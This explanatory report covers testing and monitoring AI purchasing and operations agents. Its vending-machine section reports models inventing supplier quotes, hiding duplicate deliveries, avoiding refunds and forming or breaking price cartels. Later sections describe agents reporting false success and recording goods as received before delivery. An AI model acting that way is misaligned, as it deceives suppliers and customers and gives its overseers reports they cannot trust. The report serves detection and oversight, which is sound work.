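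The test should also run a simple ordering rule on the same demand, because several of the agents above looked competent until someone compared them with such a rule. It should include false warnings as well as real disruptions, because false alarms caused 44% to 90% of the losses from typhoon warnings. It should also include a real surge in demand, to check that the spending cap leaves room for it.

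Joo and colleagues suggest checking statistically whether an agent orders less when more stock is on its way. A quicker check is to show the agent the same situation twice, with 10 more units in transit the second time. If the agent follows a sound rule and ordered at least 10 units the first time, it should order about 10 fewer the second time.

The results should be broken down by product, with separate counts of empty shelves, purchases of goods that aren't selling, and decisions where the model gave no answer. When the model gives no answer, the decision should go to a person or a backup rule instead of being treated as an order for zero.

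A simulation can't include the agents that a firm's real suppliers and customers will use, or show how the firm's own agent will behave when negotiating prices. The firm therefore also needs alarms on live orders. It can start the agent on a few products with a low order cap, so that a bad run would cost little.

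## What do AI purchasing agents do to get a better deal?

When an AI agent buys coffee for a supermarket, the purchasing ledger shows the supplier, quantity, price and delivery date, but not how the agent got that price. The agent may have lied to the supplier about having a cheaper offer, which saves the company money, at least until somebody finds out. Or it may have bargained badly and paid 30p a pack more than a better negotiator would have. Reconciliation does not catch the overpayment, because the order and the invoice show the same price.

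### A year with a vending machine

Most of the evidence on improper bargaining comes from one simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model gets $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, restocks the machine and sets prices. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers close, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

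The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year, and that balance is the score. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another, but each is scored separately.

Models often misremember prices, so a false price is not always a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

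Claude Opus 5.5 met that standard several times. In one run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The 26% saving would look like good buying in a ledger. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as the price list of a distributor that had supplied it "for months", when the real relationship had lasted about three weeks.

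Grok 4.7 told a supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for Coke when the real price was $2.55. It also wrote in its own notes that its policy was to hide duplicate deliveries. GPT-6 Sol also invented a quote, kept goods it had not been charged for, and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

Agents also saved money by not paying refunds. Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The website Claude World reports that Opus 4.6, an earlier model, listed "refund avoidance" among the year's successes in its closing review. The same model got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal, exclusive customer while it was ordering from others.

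### Price agreements that nobody kept

In the Arena, agents can fix prices with their rivals. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

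Opus 5 later broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many truces each model joined. Customers are also better off when members of a cartel break their agreement.

The table sets the models' conduct beside their average balance after a year working alone. The price agreements come from games with rivals.

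| Model | Average balance | Dealings with suppliers | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, false claim of loyalty | Organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Cited true prices | Never accepted one |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | No deception found | Joined some |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7's $10,937 | Invented a quote | Proposed them |
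| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes | Proposed or joined them in all six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | No lies found | Proposed one and broke it |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented quotes | Rejected the idea about 30 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Invented a quote, kept unbilled goods | None |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Invented a quote, hid duplicate deliveries | None |

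Each average covers only five or six runs, and the official leaderboard gives Opus 5 a margin of about $2,100 either way, so its lead over Opus 5.5 could be chance. No model is close to the game's limit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary of the benchmark, cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance.

### Does honesty cost money?

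Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but earned less. Most of the reasons that Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives for the poor result have nothing to do with honesty. The model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced Coke well above its competitors and kept the price there even when sales stopped.

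Opus 4.8 may have paid more for supplies partly because it told the truth. Opus 4.7, which used deception, got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. However, Opus 4.8 did much better when the testers reduced its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High". At "Max", it wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to condense its working memory more than twice as often. The testers suspect it did worse at that setting because it lost more information.

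Fable 5 went back to lying and still earned less than Opus 4.7. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that in a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur about 10% of the time, so these runs alone are weak evidence of a difference. Fable 5's five Arena games are stronger evidence of its tendency to collude, because it started every cartel in them. It finished behind both rivals, including GPT-5.5, which never accepted an invitation to join a cartel.

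GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance and never lied, but GPT-6 Sol, which had a slightly lower balance, lied. A firm can't tell from an agent's profit whether it bargains honestly.

The vendor's name is also a poor guide to how an agent will behave. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, a co-founder of the testing company said that Claude models "love to do price cartels", and called GPT-5.5 "basically clean". That was a fair account of the tests up to then. But in July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the $2.15 floor. By September, Opus 5.5 was refusing to collude, and GPT-6 Sol had become the first GPT model the company had caught lying to suppliers. Conduct changed from one release to the next, so a firm that has checked one version knows little about how its replacement will behave.

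### How much a simulation can prove

No real people are harmed in the simulation, and the models' reasoning often reflects this. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that lies in a simulation might not lie for a real employer.

An agent that suspects it is being tested can also become timid. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes the November result for Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th. The model recalled details from the benchmark's own paper. When a supplier went out of business, it assumed the event was staged, and it treated a customer's complaint as an exam question. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. Its rank is therefore weak evidence of how well or badly it would buy for a company. But it could have the same suspicion in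 real work, because real suppliers also reach a purchasing agent only as text in an inbox. If it mistook a real supplier for a simulated one, it might see no harm in lying to that supplier.

The instruction is a more serious weakness in the tests because it rewards only money and leaves out everyone else's losses, much as Louisville's bus plan left out late arrivals. A real employer could tell the agent to be honest and obey competition law, but these results don't show how much that would help. Still, the instruction doesn't make lying inevitable, because GPT-6 Astra pursued the same goal without lying.

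There was also no enforcement. Agents could send reports to "management", which acknowledged them and said it might or might not act, but never did. Fear of punishment does seem to affect some models. When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, its reasoning was usually about possible penalties, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that behaves well to avoid penalties may stop when it judges that nobody is watching. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, but later proposed price floors anyway.

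The least certain finding is how much the agents gained by lying. Language models play the suppliers in these tests, and *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) criticises this arrangement because it makes the suppliers' replies erratic and open to manipulation. A human sales manager might have asked to see the $1.00 quote. The tests are good evidence that current models will invent a quote under pressure to earn, but they don't reliably show how often it would work.

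### Losing without noticing

An agent can also do badly in a negotiation while its owner believes the deal was fair. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this with real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. An agent then bargained for each person on Slack, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

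Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and the same goods. In the run that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. A second run also used only Opus. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know until the end that the models differed.

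Comparing average prices would be misleading, because the two models might have traded different things. The researchers therefore compared sales of the same item across runs, using in effect

price = usual price of the item + adjustment for the run + 2.68 × S − 2.45 × B

where *S* is 1 if the seller's agent used Opus and 0 if it used Haiku, and *B* is the same for the buyer. Suppose two Haiku agents would trade a lamp for $20. An Opus seller would get $22.68 from a Haiku buyer, and an Opus buyer would pay a Haiku seller $17.55. If both sides had Opus, the advantages would nearly cancel out, at $20.23. The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly 12% or 13% on each deal. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

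In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when Opus did the selling and for $38 when Haiku did.

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 favouring neither side. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Before answering, participants had seen what their agents bought and sold in all four runs, so they had more to compare than a purchasing manager normally would. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 ranked the Haiku results higher.

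People may still be able to tell the difference. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The ends of the fairness scale represent opposite parties, so complaints from buyers and sellers could also cancel out in an average near 4. It is safer to conclude that a 12% price difference produced no clear dissatisfaction.

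The price estimates also have limits. Participants were randomly assigned a model, but the deals themselves were not random, so if Opus agents were better at finding promising trading partners, that advantage would be counted as better bargaining. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading cheap household goods with colleagues. A professional buyer who orders the same coffee every month would know its price far better than anyone knows the price of a used bike, and would probably notice a bad deal more often. Both models are now old, although firms still choose between large models and cheap ones.

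Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this did not lower the prices buyers paid. Sellers who did so got higher prices, mainly because they had set higher asking prices. The agents also lacked information about what their users already owned, and one bought a man the exact snowboard he already had.

### What sellers can gain from a weak buyer

A company's purchasing agent usually negotiates with a supplier that has more experience and better records. Fan and colleagues built a test in which such suppliers behave predictably, because a fixed program decides every price, concession and refusal, and a language model only puts the decision into words. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. It can buy from 576 suppliers modelled on data from Taobao and Tmall, two Chinese shopping platforms. About a quarter of them are fraudulent.

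In 8,647 cases, an agent bought the same item again from the same honest supplier. A human buyer would normally start from the last price and ask for a little less, but 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on.

Forgetting may be part of the reason. When a model's transcript reaches 120,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the test deletes the oldest messages. The agent then has a record of last month's price only if it saved the price in its notes, which hold at most 20 entries. Any supplier that keeps its old emails then knows more about their past dealings than the buyer. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which improved most over the year, comes from the same Alibaba team as the benchmark.

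A high profit can hide poor purchasing. GPT-5.6 Sol turned its ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million, more than any other model, but came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraud. An owner who saw that return would have little reason to check how much the model had lost to fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profit was in the middle of the range.

Real suppliers may learn to exploit such weaknesses. Anthropic warns that sellers could design their offers to attract AI agents, or hide instructions in a message to make an agent act against its owner (prompt injection). Project Deal was a friendly market and tested neither tactic.

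### Checking the claims and the prices

To catch an invented quote, a firm needs the agent's emails and the prices the agent had on file when it wrote them. A program can pick out each claim about another supplier's price and look for the matching quote or invoice. For the soda, it would find $1.00 in the email and $1.35 on the latest invoice. The agent's written reasoning helps the firm tell a lie from a mistake, but the supplier deserves a correction in both cases.

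Checking the email before it goes out is better. The firm can require the agent to link every price it cites to a saved quote, and have a program hold back any message that cites a price without a link. This would have stopped most of the false quotes above, but it would not stop a vague claim such as "we have cheaper offers".

Other kinds of misconduct leave different traces. Comparing customers' complaints with the refunds paid would have exposed Opus 5's $8.54. Comparing deliveries with invoices would catch hidden duplicate deliveries, because more goods would be received than billed, provided that warehouse staff, not the agent, record the deliveries.

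Emails are least useful for detecting silent coordination. In one game, Fable 5 wrote to a rival that it "can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices". NeuronFeed reports that it had privately reasoned that matching the rival's higher prices would probably make everyone the most money. Someone reading only the email would see an exemplary refusal. Matching a competitor's price without an agreement is generally legal, but an owner who wants to know about it needs to see the model's reasoning as well as its emails, or a record of both firms' prices over time.

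The volume of text also makes the agents hard to monitor. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), on the company's real vending machines, says that staff could still check almost every customer interaction by hand, but that reading all the agents' reasoning and messages to each other had become unsustainable. Price claims are a sensible place to start, because they are few and a program can compare them with invoices.

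Emails won't reveal weak bargaining, since a polite and truthful negotiation can still end at a bad price. For that, the firm needs a benchmark from outside the deal:

overpayment = (price paid − benchmark price) ÷ benchmark price

If the agent pays £3.30 a pack for coffee and comparable buyers pay £3.00, it overpays by 10%. This comparison works for standard goods with published prices or several recent quotes. It works less well for custom packaging or a repair contract, and it fails if every buyer in the market uses the same weak agent, because the other buyers then overpay too.

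Where there is no benchmark, the firm can copy the design of Project Deal and assign its purchases at random to two different models. The number of purchases it needs for each model is roughly

n = 16 × (spread of prices ÷ difference to detect)²

If prices for similar purchases have a standard deviation of 15%, a firm needs 16 × (15/5)² = 144 purchases with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real price difference of 5% between them. To detect a 2% difference, it needs 900. A large retailer makes that many purchases in a week, but a small firm might take years.

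A small firm could instead replay old negotiations, giving a second model the supplier's original opening offer. This costs little, but after the first reply the firm has to simulate the supplier's answers, and the simulation may concede more easily than the real supplier would. Negotiating twice with the real supplier would avoid that problem, but it would waste the supplier's time, and would mislead the supplier if the firm never meant to accept the second deal.

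Firms need to check both the prices an agent gets and whether it is honest. If they compared only prices, the agent that invented the $1.00 quote would beat an honest one. Opus 4.8 told suppliers the truth but sent more than $9,000 to one of them for a membership, and a firm that checked only honesty might have picked it.

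## Which measurements reveal a failure that raises no alarm?

A program can catch an invented price quote because the true price is on an invoice. Few silent failures contradict a record this directly, so a company needs several kinds of measurement to find them. It can check data on arrival, test for drift, compare records that should agree, and measure the eventual effects on stock, deliveries and cash. Checking data on arrival takes seconds but finds only crude errors. Measuring the eventual effects can take months, but it is the only one of these methods that measures the harm itself.

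### Checks on incoming data

A data check is a rule that a program applies to a record before other software uses it. For example, a delivery time must be a whole number between 1 and 60 days, and no invoice number may appear twice. Other rules apply to a whole file, such as requiring each shop's sales to arrive by midnight with as many rows as the till sent. Without that rule, a missing file could be mistaken for a day with no sales.

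These checks take little effort to run and can stop an error before it reaches an order, but they miss any false value that is plausible. A delivery time of 4 days for the coffee, instead of the correct 5, passes every rule above. Tighter limits catch more errors but also reject real events. If a program discards any day's sales above three times the average, it loses the first days of a real rush, when they matter most to the forecast. It is safer to keep an odd but possible value and flag it for a person to review.

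### Tests for drift

A drift test compares recent data with older data, so it can find a problem even when every single record looks normal. One common test of a model's inputs, the population stability index, divides the data into categories and calculates

index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose online orders rise from 10% to 20% of the total. The index is 0.1 × ln(2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9), or about 0.08. A common rule of thumb is to ignore values below 0.1, so this test would miss the doubling.

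Testing the inputs also can't reveal a change in how they relate to sales. When a rival shop opens across the road, the calendar, prices and promotions that feed the coffee forecast look the same as before. The change shows up only in the forecast errors, once actual sales are recorded.

Suppose the forecast for coffee is 140 packs a week, and its errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 20 packs. A rival then opens and takes 10 packs a week in sales, which is half a standard deviation. The simplest alarm is a three-sigma limit, which signals when a single week's error exceeds three standard deviations, here 60 packs. Before the rival opened, chance alone would trigger it in 0.27% of weeks. Afterwards it signals in 0.644% of weeks, so the average wait for an alarm is 1 ÷ 0.00644, or about 155 weeks.

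A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart finds small shifts sooner because it adds up the evidence from many weeks. It first divides each error by the standard deviation to get *z*, and then calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + *z* − *k*)

and signals when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* stops ordinary noise from building up. A second sum does the same for errors in the other direction. With the usual settings of *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, suppose the forecast is too high by 30, 10 and 40 packs in three successive weeks. The values of *z* are 1.5, 0.5 and 2, and the sum goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and rises to 2.5. None of the three errors comes near the 60-pack limit, but the sum is already halfway to an alarm.

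The statistics-software company JMP gives the average number of readings before each chart signals:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma limit | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For the coffee, the CUSUM chart would take about nine months to detect the shift, and the three-sigma limit would take about three years. The CUSUM chart also gives fewer false alarms. It is slower only for large shifts, which both charts detect quickly.

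A smaller *k* would shorten the nine-month wait. The best *k* is half the shift that the chart should detect, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. The usual 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, but the coffee's shift is half that size, so its *k* should be 0.25. If *h* rises to about 8.4 to keep false alarms equally rare, a standard approximation gives a wait of about 30 weeks. Daily data would not cut the wait to 38 days, because a loss of 10 packs a week is only about a fifth of a standard deviation of the noise in daily sales.

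These averages assume that each week's error is independent of the last. Real forecast errors come in runs, for example during a wet month, and a run in one direction can push the sum over its limit when nothing is wrong. The sum can also miss a real failure if the forecast keeps adjusting to recent sales. When sales fall because the shelf is empty, the forecast falls too, and its errors shrink before the sum can build up.

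### 135 false alarms a day

A false-alarm rate of 0.27% sounds low, but it applies to every item the company checks. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* derives it from the two tails of the bell curve, at 0.135% each. For a retailer that checks 50,000 items a day,

50,000 × 0.0027 = 135 false alarms a day

Checking these false alarms at five minutes each would take a planner more than 11 hours a day, and the planner would soon stop looking carefully. A CUSUM chart for each item would hardly help, since 50,000 items with one false alarm every 465 days on average would produce about 108 a day. Widening the limit to four standard deviations leaves about three false alarms a day, but the average wait to detect a shift of half a standard deviation rises to more than 11 years. Extra rules for spotting patterns speed up detection but greatly increase false alarms, according to JMP's *CUSUM and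 EWMA Control Charts*.

Monitoring items in groups works better when one fault affects many of them. Suppose a supplier's lorries start to arrive late, and stock of each of its 100 products falls half a standard deviation below normal. If the products otherwise vary independently, their average varies only a tenth as much as a single product, so the same drop is five standard deviations for the average. An alarm set at three standard deviations would almost always catch it on the first day. With 500 such groups instead of 50,000 items, the retailer would get one or two false alarms a day.

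The retailer needs to group products in several ways, such as by supplier, warehouse and software version, so that the groups match the possible causes of a failure. If it groups them only by shop, the late supplier's 100 products are hidden among thousands of others. Averaging also hides a fault in a single product, and it does not remove noise that the products share, such as a heatwave that raises sales of every cold drink.

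The company can then rank the alarms by

expected loss = chance that the fault is real × loss per day × days it would otherwise last

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the coffee has a wrong delivery time, which would lose the company 80 pack sales a year at a profit of £1 each. The expected yearly loss is £72. A 5% chance that a £40,000 payment is a duplicate has an expected loss of £2,000, so the company should check the payment first. But if the same wrong delivery time applies to 100 similar products, the expected loss is £7,200, and the company should check the delivery time first. It should group related alarms before ranking them. It should also check a few low-ranked alarms at random, because its loss estimates may be wrong.

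### When demand forecasts failed in spring 2020

The pandemic caused drift large enough to see without a CUSUM chart. The grocery-delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether shoppers will find a product in a given shop. From mid-March 2020, the accuracy of a measure of items found fell from 93% to 61%, according to a summary of Vanian's article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. The engineers realized from this drop that they had to retrain the model.

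DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, forecasts demand for each region and half-hour to judge how many drivers it needs. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, gives an account from inside the company of how these forecasts failed. The model had learned that people eat out more from March to May, so it severely underpredicted orders when restaurants closed their dining rooms. It later partly recovered without a redesign.

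The engineers tried several sensible repairs that did not work. Giving less weight to data from before the pandemic, or from its chaotic first weeks, made no difference or made the forecasts worse. Removing some of the figures on past demand also made them worse. Training the model on a full year of data instead of eight weeks helped most. Replacing the date with the day of the week, and the time of day with the time to the nearest meal, also helped.

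DoorDash judged the model by the share of orders that fell in periods when the forecast was above actual demand, and wanted that share to stay within a set range. In a three-week test, the new model was in range 95% of the time and the old one 67%. The company then sent half of its forecasts through the new model to check the effect on the business before switching completely. The test took place after the first shock, so it doesn't show that the new model would have coped in March.

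The change in spring 2020 was easy to detect because it was huge and hit everywhere at once, but the repair was hard. Anyone who knows that a supplier's delivery time is wrong can correct the number in a minute, but the error is hard to detect.

### Records that should agree

Reconciliation needs only two independent records of the same thing, without history or statistics. For purchases, the order, the delivery note and the invoice must match. This comparison should catch errors like those that Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted in a set of test documents in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*. Some invoices had a wrong total or unit price. Other documents disagreed about the quantity or the supplier's identity, or had dates in an impossible order.

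For stock, the rule is

opening stock + receipts − sales = closing stock

If a shop starts the month with 60 packs of coffee, receives 200 and sells 190, it should have 70. If a count finds 64, six are missing, but the manager can't tell from the count whether a thief took them or the supplier delivered too few. The closing figure must come from a physical count, because an ERP system works out its own closing figure by the same calculation, so the two would always match. The calculation must also include returns, breakages and transfers between shops, and the count and the records must use the same cut-off time, or a lorry being unloaded will look like a discrepancy.

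Most companies accept small differences between invoices and orders so that staff don't have to investigate trivial amounts, but a steady error can then go unnoticed. Suppose a company accepts any invoice within 2% of the order, and a supplier always charges 1.5% too much. Every invoice passes, and on £10 million of purchases the company loses £150,000. Adding up the differences over a year, counting overcharges as positive and undercharges as negative, would reveal the error because honest mistakes would mostly cancel out, leaving the consistent overcharge.

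The main expense of reconciliation is labour, for counting stock and investigating mismatches that turn out to be harmless. Reconciliation also cannot reveal a bad decision that everyone carried out correctly, such as an order based on a forecast that was too high.

### Measured outcomes

Only outcomes, such as empty shelves, late deliveries, waste and staff turnover, can show that a system has the wrong objective. They also reveal faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. But the damage has already happened by the time anyone can measure it.

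Suppose the system records a delivery time of 4 days for coffee, but actual times vary around 5 days with a standard deviation of half a day. The recorded time is then wrong by two standard deviations, and a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart of actual minus recorded times would signal after about four deliveries, or 40 days. Counting empty shelves takes longer and gives a manager weaker evidence. In six months there are about 18 deliveries, and the coffee runs out before four or five of them, when less than one would be normal. That is enough to raise suspicion, but only if somebody records shortages separately for each product.

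An outcome also has many possible causes. Sales may fall because of the software, the weather or a competitor, and telling these apart can require held-out sites or switchback trials.

### The agent's answer and the final record

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report of what it did. The report is often convincing, but suppliers and warehouses act on what is in the database.

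*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) checked agents' answers and their changes to the database separately. It gave agents 420 office tasks, written in Chinese, at a simulated company with 75 employees. Each task belonged to one department, such as finance or procurement, and started with a fresh copy of the database. A language model judged whether the agent's work supported the expected answer. A separate program ran a reference solution on another copy of the database and compared the result with the agent's copy.

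Across 124 combinations of model, agent software and tool interface, the median combination passed the answer check on 74.9% of tasks, the database check on 82.6%, and both on 67.9%. In the best combination, Kimi K3 passed the answer check on 85.5% of tasks and both checks on 76.4%, so on roughly one task in eleven its answer passed but the database was wrong. The database check is not enough alone either, because an agent that changes nothing passes it on all tasks that only involve looking up information.

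In one task, a user back from leave asked the agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent found the right account and called the right function, but it sent the word "False" as text instead of the logical value false. The software counts any non-empty text as true, so the reply stayed on. The call returned no error, and the agent reported success and quoted the updated record as evidence, so a user would have had no reason to doubt it. Only a check of the stored value, including its data type, exposed the mistake. Validating the input would have prevented it.

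A leading combination that used Kimi K3 failed 101 of the 420 tasks. Where the database was wrong, the agent had written to the wrong record or entered a wrong value in 60% of cases, and had never made the required change in another 28%.

### Checking the database without a model answer

A real company has no reference solution to compare the agent's work with, because if it had one, it wouldn't need the agent. It can still write rules that any good solution must obey. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) did this for ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in the ERP system Odoo. After each attempt, a program checked the final database against an average of 84 rules. Stock plus confirmed purchases had to cover every accepted order, supplies had to arrive before customers' deadlines, invoices had to match orders, and unrelated records had to be unchanged.

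One of the easy tasks shows why reading a purchase order is not enough to catch a failure. Four customers want 32 sound panels within six to eight days, and 27 are in stock. The cheapest supplier charges $143.53 a panel but takes 18 days to deliver, and another takes 12. A third delivers in three days but charges $380.63, which leaves a profit margin of 14% when the company requires at least 28.7%. Only the fourth, which charges $278.72 and delivers in six days, meets both the deadlines and the margin requirement. An order to the cheapest supplier would look like a good purchase to anyone who did not compare its arrival date with the customers' deadlines.

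Across 15,000 attempts with models from spring 2026, agents obeyed all the rules in 25.9% and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. Newer models would presumably do better. GPT-5.5 obeyed all the rules in 59% of attempts when it wrote code, but in only 13% when it used a web browser. Among the failed attempts by agents that wrote code, 69% broke a rule about timing, and only 13% failed to record the customers' orders properly. These agents mostly recorded the right orders but planned supplies that would arrive too late.

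In one failed attempt, an agent running on GLM-5.1 correctly worked out that it had to make 64 units and ordered the components, but then marked them as received before the suppliers could have delivered them. The database now listed stock that hadn't arrived. The stock equation would still have balanced, because it included the false receipts. The checking program caught the error by comparing the dates with the suppliers' delivery times. A real company would also want delivery notes from warehouse staff, in a record that the agent can't edit.

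Rana and Ivanov took the same precaution with prices. An agent could make its plan look cheap by entering a low price in the purchase order, so the program ignores that figure and recalculates the spending from the suppliers' offers. A final database is therefore good evidence only if the agent did not write both of the records being compared.

Writing the rules takes work. Ten ERP specialists spent about 40 hours in total on interviews and reviews to produce 29 types of task, not counting the engineers' time. The rules cover only what the database records, so they can't detect a misleading email to a supplier. They also can't detect violations of a business rule that the specialists forgot to mention.

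### Right answers from wrong calculations

A manager who asks an agent a question about stock or sales usually gets a number and can't see how the agent calculated it. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of asking which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. An agent that fails to exclude the trial accounts may still return the right region this quarter because they happen not to affect the ranking, but the same query could return the wrong region next quarter.

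Dutta and Moharir had Claude Haiku 4.5 write database queries to answer 100 questions from a public test set. For each question, the model wrote one query directly, one after a short summary of the steps, and one after a structured plan that listed the tables, filters and calculations. A program then checked both the answer and the query.

| Method | Correct answers | Correct answers whose query failed the check |
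|---|---|---|
| Direct query | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Summary first | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Structured plan first | 24 | 11 (46%) |

The counts are too small to rank the methods. For direct queries, the true share of lucky answers could be from about 32% to 77%. The program also rejects some valid queries because it can't prove that they are equivalent to the reference, so the share may well be lower than the table suggests. The model is small, the set-up was deliberately simple, and most answers were wrong, so the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is in a system that companies would use.

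When an AI answers a question by querying a database, a company can save the query with the answer and run it again on altered data. If somebody adds a trial account with enormous revenue to a copy of the database, a query that correctly excludes trial accounts still returns the same region, while a query that omits this exclusion probably returns another. Comparing databases does not reveal the error, because a question changes nothing in them.

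### Testing the checks

A check can itself fail silently. Boston and colleagues studied an early version of a system that reads audit documents. They created 120 fictional companies with ten documents each, including invoices, purchase orders, shipping papers and bank statements. They ran the system on clean documents for all 120 companies and on documents with a single planted error for 100 of them, for a total of 220 runs.

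The system had two faults that the researchers knew about. It treated every document as an invoice, and the step meant to compare documents with one another received none. That step returned "pass" every time, and the system found none of the 100 planted errors. The researchers' own monitors, which tracked measures such as missing fields and processing times, produced 10,453 warnings but could not distinguish the runs with errors from the clean ones, because the two faults affected every run in the same way and obscured all other signals.

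Boston and colleagues then sorted the warnings by severity, which left 243 for people to investigate, a 43-fold reduction. But they acknowledge that 220 of the 243 came from hidden computer files that the test software had wrongly counted as documents. The monitor that detected the invoice fault produced 10,057 warnings, about 46 in every run. Each counted as minor, so the sorting rules sent them all to automatic tracking with no human review. Anyone who read only the 243 serious warnings would have missed the invoice fault, one of the system's two basic faults. Grouping the warnings would have helped, because 46 near-identical warnings in every run amount to one warning about the whole system.

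Rana and Ivanov tested their checking program before they relied on it. An agent that did nothing had to score zero, and a known best solution had to get full marks. The program passed both tests on all 300 tasks. An earlier benchmark of airline tasks would have failed the first test, because agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

A company can do the same with its live checks by regularly sending through an invoice it knows is wrong, marked so that it isn't paid. It should also record how many documents each check compared, and treat a "pass" on zero documents as a failure. Either precaution would have exposed the failure of the comparison step in Boston and colleagues' system on the first run.

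## Can a human approver or a second AI stop a wrong action in time?

Most of the checks above find an error after it is in the database. By then the agent may have emailed the supplier or paid the invoice. To catch errors earlier, a company can add a checkpoint, where a person or program can stop or change a hard-to-reverse action before it happens. The obvious way to do this is to have a manager approve every order.

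Reviewing 400 orders a day at one minute each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. A minute is long enough to read the product, supplier, price and quantity, but not to compare the recorded delivery time with past deliveries. Errors are also rare enough to make careful reading feel pointless. If four of the 400 orders are wrong, a planner who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. That planner's approval log looks almost the same as a careful colleague's, so automation bias can go unnoticed for years. The company can measure this bias by planting known errors and counting how many the planner stops.

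### Which orders a person should see

A review is worth its cost if

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss avoided > cost of the review

A planner who costs £30 an hour costs 50p a minute. If a routine coffee order has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the planner would catch half of such errors, and each error would lose £20, reviewing the order is worth 5p. If a first order from a new supplier has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would lose £2,000, the same catch rate makes the review worth £50, which would justify more than an hour and a half of checking.

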